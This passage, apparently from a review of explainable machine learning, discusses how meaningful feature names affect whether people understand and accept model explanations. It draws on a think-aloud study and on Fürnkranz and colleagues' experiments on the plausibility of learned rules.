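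Participants who gave up a right answer often said that they had no strong view, or that the explanation seemed reasonable. Others made the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct prediction because they disagreed with a detail, such as the exact weight given to someone's occupation. People often have beliefs about which features matter, but rarely about exactly how much each one matters. Feature-based explanations with meaningful names can therefore lead people to object to details they don't know enough to judge.

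The sample was small and consisted mostly of highly educated people with machine-learning experience, and Chen and colleagues ask readers to treat the figures as exploratory. Thinking aloud may also have made participants more careful than usual. Their comments do not show which of the beliefs they mentioned actually determined their answers.

### Plausible rules and rules that people can apply

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) distinguishes two things people may mean by an interpretable model. A model is more comprehensible if people can apply it with fewer mistakes, much as in the family-tree experiment, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is comprehensible but implausible.

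Feature names strongly affect how plausible people find a model's rules. In earlier work by Paulheim, a computer found rules that predicted whether a city had a high quality of life. People gave a high rating to a rule based on the city having hosted the Summer Olympics and a low rating to one based on its numbers of bands and newly founded airlines. If the features had been named x1, x2 and x3, people could have judged only the form of the rules.

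Fürnkranz and colleagues ran five experiments, with 390 people and 2,958 judgments. In three of them, people saw pairs of learned rules and rated which was more plausible, and how strongly, on a five-point scale. The rules were about traffic accidents, quality of life, films and poisonous mushrooms. The researchers chose these topics because people would understand the rules but could not reliably tell whether they were true. They also told participants there was no need to check whether the rules were correct.

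The rules in a pair generally predicted about equally well but differed in length. People preferred longer rules about mushrooms (a rank correlation of 0.37, where 0 means no relation) and quality of life (0.20). Length made no significant difference for traffic or films. Some people may have misread "and" as adding cases rather than narrowing them. When the researchers screened participants for this mistake, the preference disappeared for quality of life, and the correlation for mushrooms fell to 0.28. The screening also raised the share of people who failed the entry quiz from 11% to 31% and from 13% to 44%, so the remaining participants may have differed in other ways.

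In another experiment, the researchers told people how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered. People preferred rules that were right more often (0.24) but ignored the number of films, although a success rate based on 55 films is much less certain than one based on 995.

The fourth experiment comes closest to testing the effect of feature names. Separate participants rated how relevant each feature or condition was to the outcome, and the researchers compared these ratings with the earlier preferences. A single relevant-looking item was often enough to make a rule plausible. For mushrooms, the correlation with a rule's most relevant feature was 0.27, while the correlation with the average relevance of its features was slightly negative (−0.11). Somebody reading a named model may therefore accept it because one feature makes sense, without questioning the others. (The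 fifth experiment used links between Wikipedia pages to estimate how well known each condition was, and found no significant effect.)

Familiarity with a subject may also change what size of model people prefer. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 100 students were expected to know more about employment than about contact lenses. The students rated larger models as more understandable for the employment data and preferred smaller models for the contact lens data. The two datasets differed in other ways, but the result is a reason to doubt that a model's ideal size is the same with and without meaningful feature names.

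### Why ratings can't replace error rates

Self-reports are good evidence of which names people find confusing. In the feature-selection study, for example, people gave "hearing (right)" a fairly low score despite its simple wording, perhaps because they didn't know the units. Thinking aloud also shows steps in people's reasoning that a test score wouldn't capture, such as working out somebody's career stage.

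But people can be wrong about what helps them. In the think-aloud study, 11 of the 26 participants preferred feature-based explanations, but seven of those 11 were more accurate with examples. Some liked the coloured words because they made reading faster, but that speed may have contributed to the lower accuracy, since others said the colours made them think less. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy with the reversed drink-driving app.

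A person can also know what a feature means without knowing how a model uses it. The people who could only guess how the model used words such as "problems" in product reviews might well have given those words the highest ratings for meaning on the Feature Understandability Scale.

Researchers could check whether the scale predicts errors by having people rate a model's features and then predict its outputs. Even if people made fewer mistakes with highly rated features, those features might have easier values or more obvious effects. To show that the names were responsible, the researchers would have to hide the names of randomly chosen features and see whether the advantage disappeared.
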